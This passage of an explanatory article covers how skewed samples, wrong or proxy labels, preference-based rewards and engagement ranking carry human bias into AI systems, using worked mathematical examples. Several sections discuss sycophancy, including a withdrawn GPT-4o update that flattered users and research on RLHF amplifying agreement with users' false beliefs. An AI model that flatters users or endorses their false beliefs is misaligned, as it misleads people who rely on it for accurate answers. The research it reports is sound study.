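# How skewed data, wrong labels and approval-based rewards carry human bias into AI systems

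## From human behaviour to model behaviour

Most AI systems today learn from records of what people did: photographs they took and labelled, loans they granted as bank officers, answers they preferred as raters, posts they clicked on. These records reflect the gaps and habits of whoever produced them, and training can pass these on to the system, sometimes in a stronger form. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists users' thumbs-up ratings among the likely causes.

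### Fitting a model to examples

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "smiling". Training starts from a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input with a recorded answer, the label. A loss function scores how far the model's output lies from the label; in the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The training program then adjusts the parameters, many times over, in whatever direction lowers the average loss. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the goal as finding the function $f$ that minimises

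$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[J(f(x),y)]$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $J$ the loss and $\hat{P}$ the distribution of the training data. Language models begin the same way. Their input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever word, or piece of a word, came next.

The average in this expression is taken over the training examples, which may not represent the people the system is later used on. The label $y$ is the answer somebody recorded, which may be wrong. The objective doesn't correct for either problem.

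Averaging also lets a large group outweigh a small one. Suppose 95 of every 100 examples come from group A and five from group B, and an adjustment lowers the error rate for A by one percentage point but raises it for B by ten. The average error rate changes by −0.95 + 0.50 = −0.45 points, so the model has improved by the only measure training uses. A more flexible model might avoid this trade-off by handling the groups separately, but it would still have to learn about B from only 5% of the data. Suresh and Guttag point out that this can happen even when the sample is perfectly representative, if B makes up 5% of the population.

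### Four places where human bias enters

Sampling comes first, because somebody has to decide whose records to include. Dataset skew is a difference between the people or cases in the training data and those the system will encounter in use. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising some subjects, including bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

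Bias can also enter through labels. Label noise means errors in the recorded answers, whether random or systematic. The noise is group-dependent when errors are more frequent for one group than for another, or tend in a different direction. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, arrests are used as a proxy for crimes, prescriptions of pain medication for pain, and health spending for health need.

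Skewed samples and bad labels are both "biased data", but they need different fixes, as an invented example from Suresh and Guttag shows. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. A colleague's model for predicting which job candidates are suitable rarely picks women, so he too collects more examples of women, but this changes nothing. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and more ratings from the same assessors carry the same bias.

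Some tasks, such as consoling somebody or picking the next video in a feed, have no recorded correct answer. Training instead uses people's approval or reactions as the reward, and pushes the system toward whatever gets them. Human bias enters through this reward, because if people approve of the wrong things, the system gets better at producing them.

Finally, a system's outputs can shape its next batch of data, creating a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops into five kinds according to which part of the process the system's decision affects. A voice assistant that misunderstands non-native speakers may drive them away, so that its new recordings come mostly from native speakers and the next version may understand non-native speakers even less. A lender learns who repays only from the applicants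 it lent to, so its decisions control which cases return as data. If it received repayment records for every applicant, whether or not it had lent to them, it could keep retraining without creating a loop. A news recommender can change its readers' opinions before their clicks come back as data. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or reduce it.

### Three meanings of "bias"

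People who argue about biased AI are often using the word in different senses.

In statistics, a bias is a systematic error, as opposed to a random error, which "balances out on the average" (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2022). A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, and averaging a hundred weighings will not correct it. If the readings instead vary randomly around the true weight, the scale is noisy, and averaging them greatly reduces the error.

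In law and in most of the fairness literature, bias means unequal treatment of groups, or unequal error between them. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision disfavours somebody because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group disproportionately. Under a federal guideline on hiring, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Bias in this sense can occur without any statistical error. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure exactly. Suresh and Guttag still treat whether the results should match it as an open question about harm.

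Psychologists use the word "bias" for a habit of human judgment, a mental shortcut that often works well but sometimes misleads in a predictable direction. Examples include giving too much weight to the first number one hears and liking to hear agreement.

These senses of bias are connected, but one does not imply another. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, their ratings contain a systematic error whenever that agreement is unwarranted. The error may affect all groups equally, since a flattering chatbot can mislead everyone to the same degree. A smile detector trained on too few pictures of women can make more errors on women than on men, even if the people who labelled the pictures judged them correctly.

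### Copying, reducing and amplifying

A model can be biased without amplifying the bias in its training data. Bias amplification means that a pattern is stronger in a model's outputs than in its training data. The basic measure is the rate in the outputs minus the rate in the training data. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women does not amplify bias if those rates match the data.

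If a company's assessors rated 50% of male and 30% of female applicants as suitable, a model that reproduces those rates has copied the bias. One that gives 50% and 40% has reduced it, and one that gives 50% and 20% has amplified it. In the amplified case, the rate for women changes by 20 − 30 = −10 points, which must count as positive amplification because the records already favoured men. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) introduced a measure to replace one from 2017 that did not distinguish between types of amplification or account for how common each group was. The new measure reverses the sign of the change where a group was already less likely than average to receive a label, then averages over every pairing of group and label. In the amplified case it gives 5 points, the average of 10 for women rated suitable, 10 for women rated unsuitable and 0 for each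 of the two pairings that involve men.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) uses the same measure. Zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, a negative value means that the model reduced the bias, and a positive value means that it amplified it. Both rates come from held-out test examples that follow the same distribution as the training set, so a change in the population cannot be mistaken for an effect of training. A model that scores zero can still be unfair. The model that merely copied the assessors, for example, selects women at three-fifths of the rate for men, well below the four-fifths in the federal guideline.

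### Training on approval

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because for many requests nobody can write down the one correct response, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the steps. Developers first train a language model to follow questions and instructions. They then collect preference data, which record the response a person chose or rated higher out of two or more, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF was the centre of attention when ChatGPT appeared, but it is now one training stage among several, alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning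 on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Preference data contain limited information. Raters in some early projects marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a choice of one response over the other. Both responses may be wrong, since the rater only has to pick the better one. Companies also gather similar data from users through side-by-side comparisons and thumbs-up buttons, although some use these data only to evaluate models, not to train them. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the rater's own beliefs. The preference for agreement is harder to detect and correct than the other two because developers' instructions to raters often do not mention it. Whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers remains an open question.

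Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%. Fitting the reward model uses the same formula in reverse to estimate scores from raters' choices. If raters pick a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 60 times in 100, the flattering answer's fitted score is about 0.4 higher. The reward model has no separate record of why the raters chose as they did.

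Adding more raters will not necessarily remove bias from preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that independent errors around a stable preference average out as the data grow, while a persistent shift in one direction remains and enters the reward, even if each rater works alone. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions cause such a shift, but have not yet tested this. The averaging argument holds whatever the cause, so it also applies when raters consistently favour agreement. The starting language model can also bias a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained reward models on identical preference data but from different language models, and found lasting differences in values that traced back to the starting model.

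The last step of RLHF has a brake on it. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the model before this step, and KL a measure of how far the responses of the one have moved from those of the other. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes toward high-reward responses and away from the starting behaviour. Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by having the model write $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score; a larger $N$ means more pressure. In neither case does anything hold the model to the proportions in which raters chose. A 60–40 preference for flattery can yield a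 model that flatters a good deal more than 60% of the time, or less, depending on where the model started and how hard the training pushes.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or sound judgment call for correction. Shapira and colleagues measure a narrower version, the average degree to which a model endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys. They assess amplification by comparing the model after preference training with the same model before it. The hiring example instead compares the model with its training data, so a model can show amplification by one comparison but not the other.

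### Ranking by predicted engagement

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, and in what order. Many are built around engagement signals, meaning measures of use or reaction such as clicks, watch time, return visits or a thumbs-up. The social network X, formerly Twitter, is unusual in having released much of its ranking code. According to the description that X (2026) published with the code, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from elsewhere that resemble what the user has engaged with, and predicts for each one the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

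$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Each post's score is a weighted sum over fifteen actions the user might take on the platform. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The highest-scoring posts go into the feed after some adjustment for variety and some filtering. A post's accuracy affects its score only to the extent that it changes what people click.

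*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in X's 2023 ranking formula, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Consider a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Counting only these two actions, it scores (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 13.5) = 0.185. A post with a 40% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.20 and ranks higher. A high enough chance of one reaction can therefore make up for the absence of another. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the company's judgment of what each reaction is worth. X can revise that judgment at will, and in the weights it published in August 2026, it cut the reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

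Recommenders then retrain on users' reactions to their recommendations. Users can react only to what the system showed them, so a post that ranked low gets few positive reactions. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data and never updated the model. Such tests cannot detect a bias that builds up over repeated rounds of training.

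### Kinds of evidence

No single research design follows a bias all the way from a human habit to a product and back.

Mathematical theory shows what must happen under stated assumptions. For example, it shows that preference training will increase sycophancy if agreeable responses are over-represented among those with high rewards, but researchers have to measure whether real reward models meet that condition. Simulations can be used to study systems too complex for a proof, and they allow changes that no outsider could make to a live platform. Li and Gao, for example, rebuilt X's ranking and replaced only the scoring rule. The results of such simulations are reliable only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones.

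In a planted-bias experiment, researchers put a known bias into the data and train a model on it. Hall and colleagues inverted some of the images in standard collections, set how strongly inversion correlated with one label, and checked whether the models exaggerated the correlation. Because they controlled the correlation, they can attribute the exaggeration to training. The experiment is less realistic, however, because inversion is a far simpler attribute than a person's sex or ethnicity.

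Studies of datasets look directly for skewed data and biased labels, but cannot show by themselves that a model learned the bias. Audits feed inputs to a deployed system or collect its outputs, then compare the results across groups. They provide the best evidence of what reaches people but poor evidence of causes, because the same unequal error rate could come from too few examples, bad labels or both, and outside auditors seldom see the training data.

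Field experiments randomly assign real users to different versions of a product, such as a feed ranked by engagement and a chronological one, so that a difference between the groups is an effect of the whole product. Li and Gao note that neither audits nor field experiments have been able to alter a single component inside the ranking algorithm. Experiments on users also use random assignment, but to study the opposite question of how a biased system affects its users' judgment.

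Often, the only evidence of which reward signals a developer added, what its internal tests found and who decided to launch comes from the company's own records. The company has a stake in that account, and outsiders cannot rerun the training with one signal left out to check it.

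## What mathematics predicts about skewed samples and wrong labels

Some biases would remain even if a model had unlimited examples and training found the best possible parameters, because they follow from the quantity that training minimises. Others come from small samples or from stopping training too early, and they shrink with more data or longer training. Researchers can use mathematics to distinguish the two kinds and predict when collecting more of the same records will help.

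### One threshold for two groups

Take a medical test whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 in two groups of patients. Group A makes up 90% of the data, and its members are ill if they score above 5. Group B makes up the other 10%, and its members are ill above 3. The model has to choose a single threshold $t$ and predict illness for everyone who scores higher. Thresholds below 3 or above 5 add errors in both groups, so the choice lies between. There, the model raises false alarms for A members who score between $t$ and 5, and misses the ill B members who score between 3 and $t$. Its overall error rate is

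$$0.9\cdot\frac{5-t}{10}+0.1\cdot\frac{t-3}{10}=0.42-0.08\,t$$

which falls all the way up to $t=5$.

| Threshold | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 2% |

The best single threshold is therefore 5, the same as it would be without group B. All of the test's errors in group B are missed illnesses, and since 70% of B is ill, the test misses two in every seven ill members of B. Having ten times as many patients in the same proportions would not change the threshold.

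Group A doesn't need to be 90% of the data for this to happen. With evenly spread scores, 51% is enough, because every step toward 5 still helps more people than it hurts. At exactly half and half, all thresholds from 3 to 5 give the same overall error of 10%, and once B is the larger group the best threshold jumps to 3 and the errors move to A. Rebalancing the sample thus decides who bears the errors of a shared rule without removing them. (If the scores bunched up in places, the best threshold could fall somewhere in between.)

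If the model can instead tell the groups apart, from a recorded group label or another feature that reveals the group, it can use a threshold of 5 for A and 3 for B and make no errors. But it has to estimate both thresholds from examples. Suppose it places each one halfway between the highest healthy score and the lowest ill score in that group's examples. With 90 patients from A and 10 from B, neighbouring scores are about 0.1 apart in A and 1 apart in B, and the model will misjudge roughly 0.6% of A and 5% of B. More data does help in this case, since with a hundred times as many patients, both error rates fall about a hundredfold.

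Real illnesses rarely begin at one exact score, so a model usually has to estimate a rate instead. The random error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a group with a ninth as many examples gets estimates about three times as noisy. Small samples can also bias predictions in one direction. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) attributes systematic underprediction to small samples combined with decision thresholds, and predicts that the effect is strongest where the outcome's rate is far from one half. The effect is usually larger for the minority group, because an algorithm that sorts people into cells has fewer minority members in each cell.

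### Minority patterns take longer to learn

A model flexible enough to serve both groups may still serve only one of them for much of its training. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the average loss into a majority part $L_1$ and a minority part $L_0$. They assume that $L_0$ has small slopes and little curvature compared with $L_1$, and that the solutions of $L_1$ are well-defined points rather than parts of a flat region. Under these assumptions, every solution of the full problem is close to a "stereotypical predictor", which solves the majority's problem and ignores the minority.

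The simplest case has one parameter $x$, with a majority loss $L_1=x^2/2$ and a minority loss $L_0=\delta(x-c)^2/2$. The majority loss is lowest at 0 and the minority loss at $c$. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the minimum of their sum is at $c/101$, about 1% of the way from 0 to $c$. A training run that starts far away moves toward both 0 and $c/101$ until the very end, when the slopes are tiny. Gradient descent, the standard training method, takes steps proportional to the slope, so it is slow to cover the remaining distance to $c/101$.

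Bachoc and colleagues checked this on image and tabular data, mostly by measuring accuracy on the training examples. In a standard ten-class photo dataset, they cut one class from 5,000 pictures to 50. One common network got almost none of that class right for about 60 passes through the data. The seven networks tested needed 145% to 450% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the small class than on the dataset as a whole. The delay was shortest for the largest network and longest for the smallest. On US census records in which high-income women made up 3% of the training set, the extra training needed was 416%. A developer who stops training when average accuracy looks good would stop well before the model became accurate on the small group.

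The delay may depend on the training algorithm. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) compares plain gradient descent with idealised versions of two popular alternatives, Adam and Muon, which rescale each step so that the model can move quickly even where the slope is small. The paper proves bounds on how long each method stays in the region where training favours the majority whatever the minority looks like. As the minority shrinks, this time grows more slowly for the rescaled methods. The proofs treat training as continuous motion, without momentum or random batches. They also show only when a model begins to favour some possible minority, which may not be the real one. In experiments on language, tabular and image tasks, the practical versions of Adam and Muon learned minority data better than plain gradient descent. But the earlier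 team found a comparable relative delay in preliminary runs with an Adam variant, so it is not clear how much a developer gains from switching.

### How a tendency becomes a rule

Amplification can also happen when a model has learned the data perfectly. Suppose two thirds of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and a new picture shows somebody cooking but gives no other clue to the person's sex. A well-trained model correctly assigns "woman" a probability of 2/3. If it must give one answer for each such picture, it maximizes accuracy by always choosing "woman". It will be right 2/3 of the time, but it will label none of the cooks as men. If it instead chose at random, with a 2/3 probability of outputting "woman", it would preserve the proportions of the data on average but be right only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of the time, or about 56%.

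Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, turned this into a theorem for calibrated models. When a calibrated model gives a set of cases a 70% probability of belonging to a class, 70% of them do. If the features carry no information, choosing the most likely class puts every case in the most common class. If the features fully determine the class, the predicted proportions match the true ones. Between these extremes, choosing the most likely class can inflate a class's share by no more than the average probability that the model places on wrong answers. For the cooks, this limit is 4/9 and the actual inflation is 1/3. Better features therefore reduce this kind of amplification, but calibration alone does not prevent it.

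Pictures usually give some clue, so the effect tends to be partial. In a well-known image-labelling case, female cooks outnumbered male ones two to one in the data and five to one in the model's output. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) works out how the effect depends on the strength of the clues. It assumes two classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread and are independent of each other within each class. If one class makes up 75% of cases and the class averages are two standard deviations apart, the paper's formula implies that the most accurate classifier predicts the common class about 79% of the time. If the averages are half a standard deviation apart, that rises to almost 99%. If the classes are equally common, there is no amplification.

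Leino and colleagues call this amplification unavoidable, in the sense that any correction reduces accuracy. They also identify an avoidable kind, which occurs when there is too little training data. Gradient descent then overweights weakly informative features, and if most of those point toward one class, the model overpredicts that class even when the two are equally common. Adding training data or deleting the weak features reduces this error. In one network they had trained to predict whether people would call a face attractive, deleting such features removed 95% of the bias in its predictions. Neither kind explains every case. In image experiments, Hall and colleagues found amplification mainly where the group was easier to recognise than the class.

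Choosing the most likely class can distort the voter lists that US campaigns buy. Many states do not record voters' race, so vendors predict it from names and addresses. Dong and colleagues compared one vendor's labels with the race that 6.4 million North Carolina voters had reported themselves. The vendor's labels included 28.2% fewer African Americans and 10.1% more white voters than the voters' own reports. Of the 28.2 points, 16.3 came from errors in the model's probabilities, which the theorem does not cover, and 11.9 came from choosing the most likely group. Choosing the most likely group favours whichever group is most common, so it inflated the number of Asian voters in Hawaii and the number of African Americans in Washington, DC.

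Drawing labels at random in proportion to the probabilities removed the 11.9 points but cut accuracy from 84.4% to 77.6%. Drawing at random also helps keep repeated training stable when a model's outputs become its later training data, according to *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). A third method kept accuracy at 84.1%. It labels the whole list at once, so that each group's total matches the sum of the probabilities, and departs from the most likely label only where the probabilities were close. It relies on some cases being clearer than others, so it could not raise the 56% for cooks in pictures without clues.

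### Random errors and one-sided errors

So far the labels have been correct. Now let $p$ be the true chance that a patient with certain features is ill, and $\tilde p$ the chance that the patient's record reads "ill". If doctors record a share $a$ of ill patients as healthy and a share $b$ of healthy patients as ill, then

$$\tilde p=(1-a)\,p+b\,(1-p)$$

The first term covers ill patients whom doctors recorded as ill, and the second covers healthy patients whom doctors recorded as ill. A model trained on the records learns $\tilde p$ rather than $p$, because the records don't show who was actually ill.

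If doctors err equally often in both directions, at a rate $e$, the formula becomes $\tilde p=e+(1-2e)p$. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ and $p$ lie on the same side of one half. With 30% of records wrong, a true chance of 0.7 looks like 0.58 and a true chance of 0.4 looks like 0.46, so a model that predicts the more likely label still makes the right decision in both cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the result to error rates that vary from case to case but do not depend on the true label. One group's records can therefore contain far more errors than another's without changing the best decisions, provided that positive and negative cases within each group are equally likely to be mislabeled and the model can tell the groups apart.

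The protection has limits. Because 0.58 is closer to one half than 0.7 is, the model needs roughly seven times as many records to detect the difference from one half equally reliably. The predicted probabilities also become inaccurate. When 30% of the labels are wrong, the predictions all fall between 0.3 and 0.7, so a hospital that treats only patients with a predicted probability above 0.8 would not treat anyone.

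The effect of wrong labels also depends on the type of model. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved that two common methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, still approach the best possible error rate as data grow, under conditions that are met when labels are wrong at random less than half the time. Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes bell-shaped classes and estimates how common each one is, generally does not unless the classes are equally common. In their example, one class makes up 10% of cases and 30% of labels are wrong. Of every 34 cases with the rare label, 27 then belong to the common class, which badly distorts what the method infers about the rare class. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) reaches a favourable answer for neural networks, as its title indicates.

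None of this protects against errors that mostly go one way in one group. Suppose doctors record 40% of group B's ill patients as healthy and make no other mistakes. For group B, $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0, so $\tilde p=0.6p$. If a patient's true chance of illness is 0.7, the model estimates 0.42 and predicts healthy instead of ill. The model predicts illness for patients from B only when their true chance is above 0.83, compared with 0.5 for patients from A.

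The flip happens only if the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose B makes up 10% of the data and patients with the same features have the same true chance of illness in both groups. A model that cannot see the group then learns 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.67 for everyone and decides correctly. Seeing the group therefore causes errors for B here, although it removed them in the threshold example. Whether the model should see the group depends on whether the groups differ in illness or only in their records, which we cannot tell from the records themselves.

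In practice the two problems may occur together. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) built a synthetic population of 10,000 people in which 40% of the minority's positives were recorded as negative and 20% of the majority's negatives as positive. The opposite error had a rate of 5% in each group. By the formula above, a model that handled the groups separately would classify people as positive only if their true chance of being positive was at least 0.82 in the minority or 0.40 in the majority. The relationship between features and outcome also differed between the groups. A single linear model followed the majority's pattern and tended to misclassify the minority's positives as negative. Both the shared rule and the wrong labels make this error more likely, so the example cannot show how much each contributed.

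### Why more data may not help

As the number of records grows, random variation averages out and the share of patients recorded as ill settles near $\tilde p$. In 100 records of group B patients whose true chance of illness is 0.7, that share will be near 0.42, give or take 0.05. About one time in twenty, it will exceed one half by luck and lead to the right decision. With 10,000 records, the share stays within about 0.01 of 0.42, so the model almost always makes the wrong decision.

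No algorithm can correct this from the records alone. A group with a true chance of illness of 0.7 and 40% of its illnesses unrecorded produces the same records as a group with a true chance of 0.42 and every illness recorded. Im and Grigas (2023) proved a general version in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. If the error rate can depend in any way on the case and its true label, then for every learning method there are situations where an excess error proportional to the average noise rate remains, however large the sample. Their matching upper bound shows that ordinary training is about as good as any other method in the worst case. But this bound is loose. For plain error rates, it allows an excess of three times the noise level, so it is uninformative once that level reaches one third.

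Correcting this error requires information from another source. If the hospital knew that doctors missed 40% of cases in group B, it could divide 0.42 by 0.6 and recover 0.7. It could estimate that 40% from a few hundred patients with carefully verified diagnoses, but not from millions of ordinary records.

Giving a model more information about each person can make its predictions worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) considers a model that predicts arrests as a proxy label for crime. Two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. Including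 neighbourhood in the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

Their theorem compares the best possible predictions of the proxy with and without an extra feature, measuring squared error on the true outcome. In its simplest form, it assumes that predictions change linearly with that feature. Leaving the feature out is then better if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra features help as usual. The theorem is hard to apply because its condition involves the true outcome, which nobody has recorded.

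This theorem covers adding features, while the evidence that adding people can increase true bias comes from simulation and experiment. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) took census records of who earned over $50,000 and treated income as a biased stand-in for what a person's skills deserved. They simulated the deserved labels by changing enough women's labels to positive that the women's rate matched the men's. They trained a model on the original labels, starting with 10 examples and adding up to 200 more with a method that picks examples partly to improve fairness. Measured against the original labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap shrank as examples were added, but against the simulated labels it was less accurate for women and the gap grew.

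They saw the same pattern in the detection of offensive tweets, where the model's accuracy on tweets in African American English fell further behind. For that test, they deliberately took each label from the most biased rater available, and for both datasets they chose to present some of their starkest results. The experiments show that the measured gap and the true gap can move in opposite directions, but not how often this happens.

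### Equalising error rates on wrong labels

Developers often try to fix unequal error rates between groups by requiring equal rates during training, but they can check those rates only against the recorded labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) shows that if one group's labels are wrong, this requirement can harm the group whose labels are right.

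In the researchers' opening example, two yes-or-no features describe each person, and the first alone determines the true label. Group A has 100 people, all correctly labeled. Group B has 400, and the records wrongly list about 70% of its negatives as positives. The model must catch the same share of recorded positives in both groups. A model trained on A alone would be 100% accurate. The researchers present one shared rule as the best that meets the requirement. It catches half the recorded positives in each group and misclassifies half of group A.

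The example does not quite support the paper's point, because the harm to group A comes from sharing a rule with group B. Among people who lack the first feature, the pooled records contain 140 positives and 110 negatives, so even without any fairness requirement the most accurate shared rule labels everybody positive. That rule also misclassifies half of group A. It meets the fairness requirement because it catches every recorded positive in both groups, and it makes 110 errors on the recorded labels, compared with 250 for the paper's rule.

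Their first theorem makes a stronger case. It takes two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has random errors in both directions. One rule serves both. Let $T$ be the share of true positives that the rule labels positive, and $F$ the share of true negatives that it labels positive. In the clean group the measured rate is $T$. In the noisy group only a fraction $q$ of the recorded positives are real, so the measured rate there is $qT+(1-q)F$. The two can be equal only if

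$$(1-q)(T-F)=0$$

Since $q$ is below 1, $T$ must equal $F$. The rule then labels ill and healthy people positive at the same rate, which makes it useless for both groups. If half of the people are positive and 30% of the noisy group's labels are wrong, $q$ is 0.7. A good rule with $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$ then scores 90% in the clean group and 66% in the noisy one, so it looks unfair even though it treats both groups identically.

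The theorem assumes exact equality and a rule that ignores group membership. In this example, if the developer tolerates a difference of two percentage points, $T$ can exceed $F$ by up to 6.7 points, which is still very little.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on the census income data by flipping 30% of women's labels at random and leaving men's labels alone. Requiring the model to have nearly equal true positive rates for men and women lowered its accuracy from 80.39% to 72.97% for men and from 91.62% to 88.32% for women. The share of lower-income men wrongly classified as high earners rose from 47% to 84%. Men and women differ in these data, so the harm can occur even when the assumption of identical groups does not hold exactly.

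A model can also pass the fairness check on the recorded labels but fail it on the true ones. In a second example, a quarter of group B's labels are wrong, and the resulting rule catches 50% of recorded positives in each group. Judged by the true labels, it catches 50% in group A and 67% in group B. The paper's general formula for such hidden gaps assumes that, among cases with the same recorded label, the prediction is unrelated to the true label. A model that has learned to predict the true label despite some of the errors would violate this assumption, so the formula is less reliable than the examples.

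### When pooling widens the gap between groups

In several of these cases, the outcome depended on whether two groups shared a model. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studies that choice. It uses "amplification" in a different sense from the one above. It divides the gap in test error between groups under one pooled model by the gap under two separate models, and a ratio above 1 means that pooling amplifies the gap. In the threshold example, the pooled model has a gap of 20 points, while separate models with ample data would have none.

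The theory covers ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and a simplified linear version of a neural network. It assumes bell-shaped data, and its formulas are exact only in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and parameters grow in proportion. In this setting, pooling can widen the gap even when the groups are the same size and no misleading cue is present, if features relate to outcomes differently in each group. In the cases examined, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap, and smaller models generally reduced it. With very short training or a heavy penalty, the ratio stayed close to 1.

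For models with more parameters than examples, longer training made the amplification worse before it levelled off. This seems to conflict with the advice of Bachoc and colleagues to use larger networks and train them for longer. But Bachoc's team mostly studied when a model fits the minority's training examples, while the amplification result concerns performance on new cases. A large model may well fit all its minority examples and still generalise poorly from them. Bachoc's team also warns that large models can pick up misleading correlations.

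Pooling the groups' data can also help the group with worse labels. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, flipped 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones, and trained networks to tell low digits from high ones. When each colour had its own network, accuracy was much lower on green digits than on red. A single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because the green digits benefited from the cleaner red labels. In this experiment the colours were equally common, the digits looked alike apart from colour, and labels were flipped in both directions. In Wang, Liu and Levy's opening example, the wrong labels all erred in one direction and came from the group that supplied 80% of the data, and pooling halved the other group's accuracy.

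## What mathematics predicts about rewards learned from approval

When a rater prefers an agreeable answer, the record of that preference is accurate, unlike a hospital record that lists an ill patient as healthy, which a second examination could correct. Shapira and colleagues analyse the case where a reward model learns such preferences perfectly from unlimited data and training then optimises the reward exactly. Small samples and badly fitted models cannot cause drift toward agreement in this case, so any drift comes from the preferences and from how strongly training optimises for them.

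### From a 60–40 preference to a reward

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. Suppose also that raters choose a response that agrees with this false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The difference between the two rewards under the Bradley–Terry formula is then the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set the reward for correcting to 0 and the reward for agreeing to 0.405.

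Training then maximises the reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model. For each prompt $x$, the response probabilities that do this best are

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

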